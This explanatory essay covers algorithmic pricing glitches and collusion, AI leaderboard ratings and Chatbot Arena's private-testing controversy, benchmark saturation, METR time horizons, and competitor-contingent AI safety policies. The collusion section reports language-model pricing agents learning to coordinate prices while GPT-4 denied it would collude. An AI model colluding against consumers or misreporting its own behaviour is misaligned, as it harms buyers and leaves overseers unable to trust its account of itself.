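On the evening of 12 December 2014, the repricing tool RepricerExpress listed thousands of items on Amazon's British site for as little as a penny. The fault lasted about an hour. One games retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders.

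Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a "self-reinforcing loop" of price changes. This is possible, since programs that undercut each other can push prices down very quickly. But RepricerExpress said it was still looking for the cause, and Channel 4 News reported three days later that it remained unclear. A simple software error could have produced the same prices.

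A working minimum price would have prevented the worst losses in either case. If a seller had set a £20 minimum for a £25 game, the game might have sold for £20 but not for a penny. A minimum also stops an ordinary undercutting loop. If two sellers have minimums of £20 and £22, the price falls to just below £22, which the second seller can't match. If the minimums reflect costs, competition should produce roughly this price.

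RepricerExpress was supposed to keep prices from falling below sellers' minimums, but Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* reports that this safeguard failed. The minimum therefore had to be enforced somewhere the tool could not override it. According to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, Amazon had announced such a system for its British site the week before the fault. From 14 January 2015, sellers could set price limits that Amazon would enforce. If they set none, Amazon would take down listings whose prices looked like mistakes.

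### Do algorithms raise prices in practice?

Pricing software can also make goods cheaper. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied Amazon, where sellers bid for advertising space in search results. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they used data from nearly 2,400 repeated product searches and estimated that about a third of sellers rely on pricing algorithms. They argue that these algorithms learn to bid less for advertising, which reduces sellers' costs and leads to lower prices.

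This happens when shoppers compare only a few products. When they compare many, prices rise instead. Sellers set advertising costs by competing with each other, so these costs are not a fixed reference. Coordination of the kind that raises prices can therefore also lower them by reducing advertising costs.

People also don't always raise prices when a program recommends it. In a laboratory experiment with three sellers, *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* tested two programs designed to recommend collusive prices. One program recommended mild punishments for undercutting, and market prices fell. The other recommended a strategy that no seller could profitably abandon, which led to a wider range of results, including more collusive ones.

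Critics also doubt that results from simulations apply to real shops. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Training the programs in advance helps only partly, because they learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It then partly recovered, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

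Newer methods have weakened the objection about speed. Frick's programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same rate. Language models did so within 300 periods without special training. But when one of the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations entered and left the market at random, the profit measure fell below 60%. Fish and colleagues also note that the market in their study was much simpler than real ones.

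The simulations show that prices can rise without an agreement, but data from real markets are better evidence of how often this happens. In the petrol and online studies, the clearest price increases came in markets with few sellers, either when all of them used pricing software or when one used a resetting strategy.

### What the law can reach

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, and a shop can follow a rival's public price without agreeing to anything. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that competition law therefore can't solve the problem, and that governments should regulate when and how firms set prices. In the example of the fast and slow headphone shops, a rule that made both set their prices at the same time each day would bring the price back to £40. The rule might not stop programs that learn to punish price cuts, because they can respond the next day.

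In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that existing law can cover learned coordination by treating it as a tacit agreement. Courts could then order firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling their prices or hiding price information from the public.

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it used a secret algorithm to identify products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised those prices, and kept them high once the rivals followed. Amazon rejects the allegations, and Knowledge at Wharton describes the case as ongoing. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

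Asking the software whether it will collude may not help. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of the market. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that a test of a language model would also have to reproduce the data the model receives and how often it sets prices.

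## Leaderboards and benchmarks

Unlike prices, the ratings on many AI leaderboards have no unit such as pounds or dollars, because they come only from contests between the models on the list. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were using the ratings to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

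### From votes to ratings

Most such ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each contestant a positive strength and assumes that a contestant of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). A rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, usually one on which 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength. A contestant with a lead of *d* points then wins with this probability:

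1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Lead in points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The *Elo* system, familiar from chess, uses the same curve but updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If *K* is 20, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for winning and loses about 13 for losing. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stays the same even if every player improves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, explains that the site began with Elo and later switched to fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to all the votes together.

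Both methods use only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. The neighbours who only matched each other's room temperature had the same problem. If a model's rating stays at 1,300 for a year, the model and its rivals may all have stayed the same, or they may all have improved at the same rate.

### How the other contestants affect a rating

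If the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly, adding or removing models would change the rating gap between two others only by chance. In practice, models have different strengths and weaknesses, so the gap can depend on which other models are included. Suppose models A and B each win half of their contests against each other, but A beats a weaker model, C, 90% of the time and B beats it only 70% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the best-fitting ratings put A 53 points ahead of B. If the site then replaces C with a weak model that B beats 90% of the time and A beats 70% of the time, B leads by 53 points, although neither A nor B has changed.

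Retiring a model can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues simulated contests between four models on two kinds of task, with mostly the first kind at the start and mostly the second later. When one model dropped out halfway, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four played throughout. The missing model's old results still affected every model's rating, but it could not compete on the newer tasks. They counted 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models that the site had almost stopped showing, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

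An operator can fix the rating scale by keeping one model unchanged and holding its rating at, say, 1,000. A model rated 1,200 should then beat this *anchor* about 76% of the time in any year. But the result also depends on what voters ask. Questions in Russian rose from 1% of those on Chatbot Arena in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so an anchor that was bad at Russian would have become easier to beat without changing. Anchors also become less useful as other models improve. Leads of 800 and 900 points correspond to win rates of 99.0% and 99.4%, which take thousands of votes to tell apart.

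### Ranking a cycle

No rating can put three agents in a sensible order if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, designed a method that can handle such cycles. It imagines a population of players who choose between the agents:

1. Everyone starts with the same agent.
2. Very occasionally, one player tries a different agent.
3. Players copy one another, favouring agents that do well, until the new agent has either taken over or died out.
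4. The method calculates the share of time that the population spends with each agent in the long run, and ranks the agents by that share.

In the cycle, a population that uses A switches to C, then to B, then back to A. The parameter α sets how strongly players favour success. When α is large, even a narrow winner nearly always takes over, so the population spends a third of its time on each agent and the three tie. It spends almost no time on a fourth agent that loses to all three, because it abandons that agent and hardly ever returns.

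When α is smaller, the margins of victory matter too. If C beats A so narrowly that its takeover is half as likely as each of the other two, the population stays with A twice as long as with B or C. The shares are then 50% for A and 25% each for B and C.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to agents for Go, poker and simulated football. It needs much less computation than finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, but its results depend on which agents take part. The shares always add up to one, so they can't show whether the whole group has improved.

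### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

These methods assume that the results are a fair sample of how each model performs, which may not be true if developers can choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues studied about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a rating only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no unreleased versions from academic laboratories.

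Large companies also received more data about what users ask. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

This data is valuable because users repeat one another. Users repeated 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 word for word the following month. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the opponent and GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

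| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the model did no better on a test of general knowledge. It may have improved in other abilities that the test didn't measure.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, rejected several of the criticisms. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions, so the experiment does not measure a gain in ratings from human voters. Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

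The two sides' figures are closer than their argument suggests. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

Arena agreed that it shows the best models more often and said this gives users a better experience. A high rating therefore brings a model more contests, and the data from those contests can help its developer raise the rating further.

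In response to the study, Arena planned to state that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the new model's rating "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

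### What picking the best version adds

The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a rating. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle this, partly because they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

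A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions, and each rating has a random error that follows a bell curve. The standard error, which is the typical size of this error, is about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes against similar opponents. For the ratings in Singh and colleagues' own tests it was roughly 10 points or more. The highest rating is then too high by these amounts on average:

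| Versions tested | Standard errors too high | Points, if the standard error is 6.3 | Points, if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 22 |

The best of 27 equally good versions would therefore look 13 to 20 points better than it is. Users would barely notice such a difference, since a lead of 20 points means winning 53% of contests, but it can move a model several places up a crowded list. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But when a company publishes only the higher rating, these chance differences always work in its favour.

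Fresh votes reduce the error. The expected error halves if the chosen version receives as many votes after the choice as before, and it disappears if the site discards the earlier votes.

Versions can also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions and the random errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring version would then appear about 28 points better than average, and half of that lead would be real. Arena says such testing benefits developers by helping them find their best model. But the tests identify the model that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most useful one elsewhere.

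### Fixed tests and saturation

A model's score on a fixed list of questions with known answers doesn't depend on its rivals. If it scores 70%, it still scores 70% when a better model comes along. But the testing procedure has to stay fixed too. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had modified the test. Reiter thinks this might be justifiable but that it makes comparison with other systems meaningless.

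Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Developers can train their models on similar questions, or on the test itself if it leaks. Even without this, models may improve until they all score close to the maximum, which is known as *saturation*. It is then hard to tell from the scores which model is better, and mistakes in the answer key can affect scores more than the remaining differences between models.

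One remedy is to combine old and new tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that the model's score depends on the gap between them. This resembles a Bradley–Terry rating with tests as the opponents, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty still leaves the predicted scores unchanged. But unlike a rival model, a frozen test can't improve, so its difficulty can serve as a fixed reference point for the scale. Harder tests can then replace older ones as they saturate, provided some models have taken both.

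Another remedy is to use questions that nobody has answered, so that developers can't train on the answers. Epoch AI now offers a version of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, that consists of open problems. But once someone publishes a solution, that problem is no longer a fair test for later models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead used easy questions and marked them more strictly. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was already nearly saturated. Under the stricter rule, a model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. The same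 five models passed an average of 85.8% of the groups.

Strict marking also widened the gaps between the models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under strict marking. Some of the wider gap arises because small error rates compound. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy on single tries but passed 92.4% of the groups, so most of its errors must come from a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

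The test is less informative about how models compare with people. Four people tried the original question in each group, and Kelly and colleagues kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. People still got 9.2% of these answers wrong, mostly through slips, and the best models made fewer errors. Nobody tested whether people could pass the stricter rule. Someone making random mistakes at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

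The choice of questions also depended partly on the models available at the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong between May and July 2026, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. The list is now fixed, so later models don't affect which questions are included, and 432 of the questions are kept private so that developers can't train on them. Kelly and colleagues still expect to need new questions, because they consider the standard of basic reliability "a moving target".

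### Measuring AI in human time

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and AI developers can't change that by competing with one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR gives each model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

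This measure can also saturate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and few were long enough to find its limit.

METR published new results in November 2026 on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that this progress is becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months. But METR had to estimate most of the human completion times, because having people do such long tasks is expensive.

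Tasks that need judgement are even harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came close to METR's standard, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are so few tasks of this kind that it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

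The horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Equal proportional increases in the time tasks take humans don't necessarily represent equal progress for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

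Human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in them could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend without changing its slope. The human-time measure is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to their level of ability, although its appeal was that it provided a level.

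High reliability is especially difficult to measure this way. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Does competing for first place speed up progress?

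A Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues consider such quick changes unlikely unless companies were testing several versions at once. The changes don't show that AI improved noticeably in a week.

Over longer periods, some of the improvement is clearly real. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot study used only one task, but a model couldn't produce that result just by writing answers that voters like.

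The main evidence that scores exaggerate progress comes from AI companies' data on their own employees' work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives OpenAI's figure as about 16 minutes and Google's as about nine.

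These ratios don't show that competition inflated the scores by that much. Naam extrapolated from Epoch AI's index rather than using METR's direct measurements, and employees' requests are often vaguer than test questions. Still, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Models could therefore improve faster on benchmarks than at work even if no developer cared about its rank.

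Nobody has separated the effect of competing for rank from the other reasons to build better models. Developers would want their models to be useful to customers even without a leaderboard, and there is no comparable group that ignored the rankings. The case for leaderboards is strongest when a new test reveals a weakness that developers then fix, and weakest near the top of a crowded list, where a gain of 20 points can decide who comes first but changes only about three votes in every hundred.

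## Safety commitments that depend on competitors

AI developers also race to be first with more powerful systems, and safety work can slow them down. A developer can promise to meet a fixed safety standard whatever its rivals do, or it can make a *competitor-contingent commitment*, a promise whose content or force depends on what those rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced much of its fixed safety promise with conditional promises.

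### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

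The race has two more parameters, *µ* and *enmity*, *e*. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so cutting corners gains little. Enmity determines how a team values a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

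Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, *µ* is 1, and neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If both choose a safety of 0.5, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 wins one more race in every hundred, and each win is worth 0.5 because the AI works half the time, so the gain is 0.005. In the half of races the team would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, which is a loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

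Both teams would be better off if both were completely safe. Each would still win half the time, and its AI would always work. But a team that expected its rival to be completely safe would do better by cutting corners.

In general, teams that know nothing choose a safety of *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

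| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

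More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak gambles, like the contestant who is 10 points behind with one round left. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety just below 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to none. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, so that the second team could win only by taking no precautions. This leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

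Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of every team's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. This can happen when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, as the last row of the table shows.

Complete ignorance is safest in the model partly because the teams have accurate beliefs about how much capabilities vary. Information can make a race safer if it corrects an exaggerated fear of losing. For example, if two teams with an enmity of 1 underestimate the variation, believing that *µ* is 0.5 when it is 2, they expect a close race, choose a safety of 0.25 and cause a disaster 75% of the time. If they could see each other's capabilities, the risk would be 42%. This fits AI Impacts' suggestion that rivals are less tempted to race when they can see who is ahead.

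The model is too simple to estimate real risks because it assumes that each team makes one decision, one team wins everything, and nobody can negotiate. It also covers only what teams know about rivals' capabilities, while developers who promise to match each other's precautions need to know about rivals' safeguards.

### A fixed promise and its exception

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and the safeguards that each would require.

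If a model reached one of these thresholds before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was theft, delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore an absolute objective with an exception that depended on what competitors did.

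Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made competitors' behaviour central. Anthropic argued that society faces the combined risk from all developers, whatever any one of them does. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

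The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is large for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic's plans include logging all its critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and publishing risk reports with outside review. It recommends that every developer show that its models would not make even state-backed attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing the weights. It also recommends that developers guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

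Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and on 2 December 2026 its website still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

### The three conditional promises

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations. In it, "highly capable" roughly means AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

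| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, delaying as needed |
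| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

The leader's promise to wait lasts only as long as its lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to show that its model is safe. It has to wait, but if its competitors keep working, they will catch up after six months and its obligation will end. Likewise, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be only as careful as its lead allows.

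The condition in the promise about careful competitors includes a fixed standard, because those competitors must be able to argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If one of them abandons its safeguards, the condition fails and Anthropic no longer has to match anyone. If the promise itself set a minimum standard, Anthropic would have to meet it even when a competitor didn't.

Neither promise to delay applies if even one close competitor has weak or unknown safeguards, because Anthropic then isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. The race model predicts the most danger in this same situation.

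If two developers each promised to be careful as long as the other was, both could be careful, or each could wait for evidence that the other is being careful. Mutual disarmament has the same two possible outcomes. FairBot programs solve this problem by reading or running each other's code, but developers mostly see only what their rivals choose to publish. Anthropic accepts that it will often have too little information to tell whether one of its situations applies.

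Critics can fairly argue that the promises to delay bind nobody, because the conditions may never hold, Anthropic judges whether they do, and its board can change the policy. Other parts of the policy don't depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and tell the public when it has removed information from one. The older promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic replaced it before a competitor had created the situation Anthropic feared.

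GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

The policy also leaves Anthropic free to do more than it has promised. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it considered this appropriate. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the pause would last six weeks, or possibly longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The pause shows that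 a developer may act alone without being obliged to, but not that it would do so if it had more to lose.

### Deciding when the promises apply

The first two promises depend on whether a model is highly capable, which is difficult to judge. Under Anthropic's definition, AI is highly capable if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two ordinary years' worth.

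Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes the case where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. These statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model in the sense of its own policy. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive.

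An outside review was similarly inconclusive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

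METR had access to private data but could not publish all of it. Anthropic removed some material, including forecasts for future models, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Conditional promises are generally difficult for this reason. Competitors need evidence about each other before they can commit to matching each other's safety measures, and some of that evidence could also help them develop models faster.

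### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

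If two developers both followed this last requirement and judged each other accurately, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The less protective developer could not lower its safeguards further, because it would have to be more protective than the other to do so. But a third developer with no such rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level, unless the condition about overall risk stopped them.

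The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Google DeepMind's own adoption of these safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them too. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not promise to remain more careful than the developer whose behaviour leads it to relax its safeguards.

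### Measuring risk against what is already available

Clauses that make safety commitments depend on competitors rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. If anyone can download a model that helps with a cyberattack, refusing to release a similar one prevents few attacks. This reasoning is sound for a single decision if everyone else's behaviour is fixed.

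A safety commitment that limits only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from competitors' models, can fail when several developers adopt it. Suppose two companies each sell a model that gives an attacker all the help needed for an attack. Withdrawing either model alone would not prevent the attack, because the attacker could use the other. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although withdrawing both models would prevent the attack.

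Marginal risk can also accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the models on the market carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, and developers release a new model only if it adds no more than one percentage point. After 20 releases the total risk could be 25%, even though every release passed the test.

A baseline from a fixed date avoids this, because later releases can't change it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic assessed help with weapons by comparing what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could have done with online resources from 2023. Version 3.4 still uses the AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds, on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

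Anthropic also restricts how it may use the marginal-risk argument. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't limit the total risk.

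### How matching rules behave over time

Suppose two developers each promise to be as careful as the other, and their care could be scored out of 100. Two scores of 80 satisfy both promises, but so do two scores of 30. The loop gain is exactly one, so the common level can drift.

Small errors are likely, because developers know their own precautions in detail and see only part of their rivals'. Suppose two developers both start at 80 and take turns revising their safeguards, each trying to match the other but underestimating it by 2%. The first revision takes one developer to 78.4, and the next takes the other to 76.8. After 20 revisions, the score is 80 × 0.98²⁰, or about 53.

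A rule to match or exceed the rival's safeguards, and never to lower one's own, prevents this. The table compares the two rules after 20 revisions. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real developer's safety.

| Rule | Estimates always 2% too low | Estimates 2% too high or too low at random |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | 53 | Usually within 7 points of 80 |
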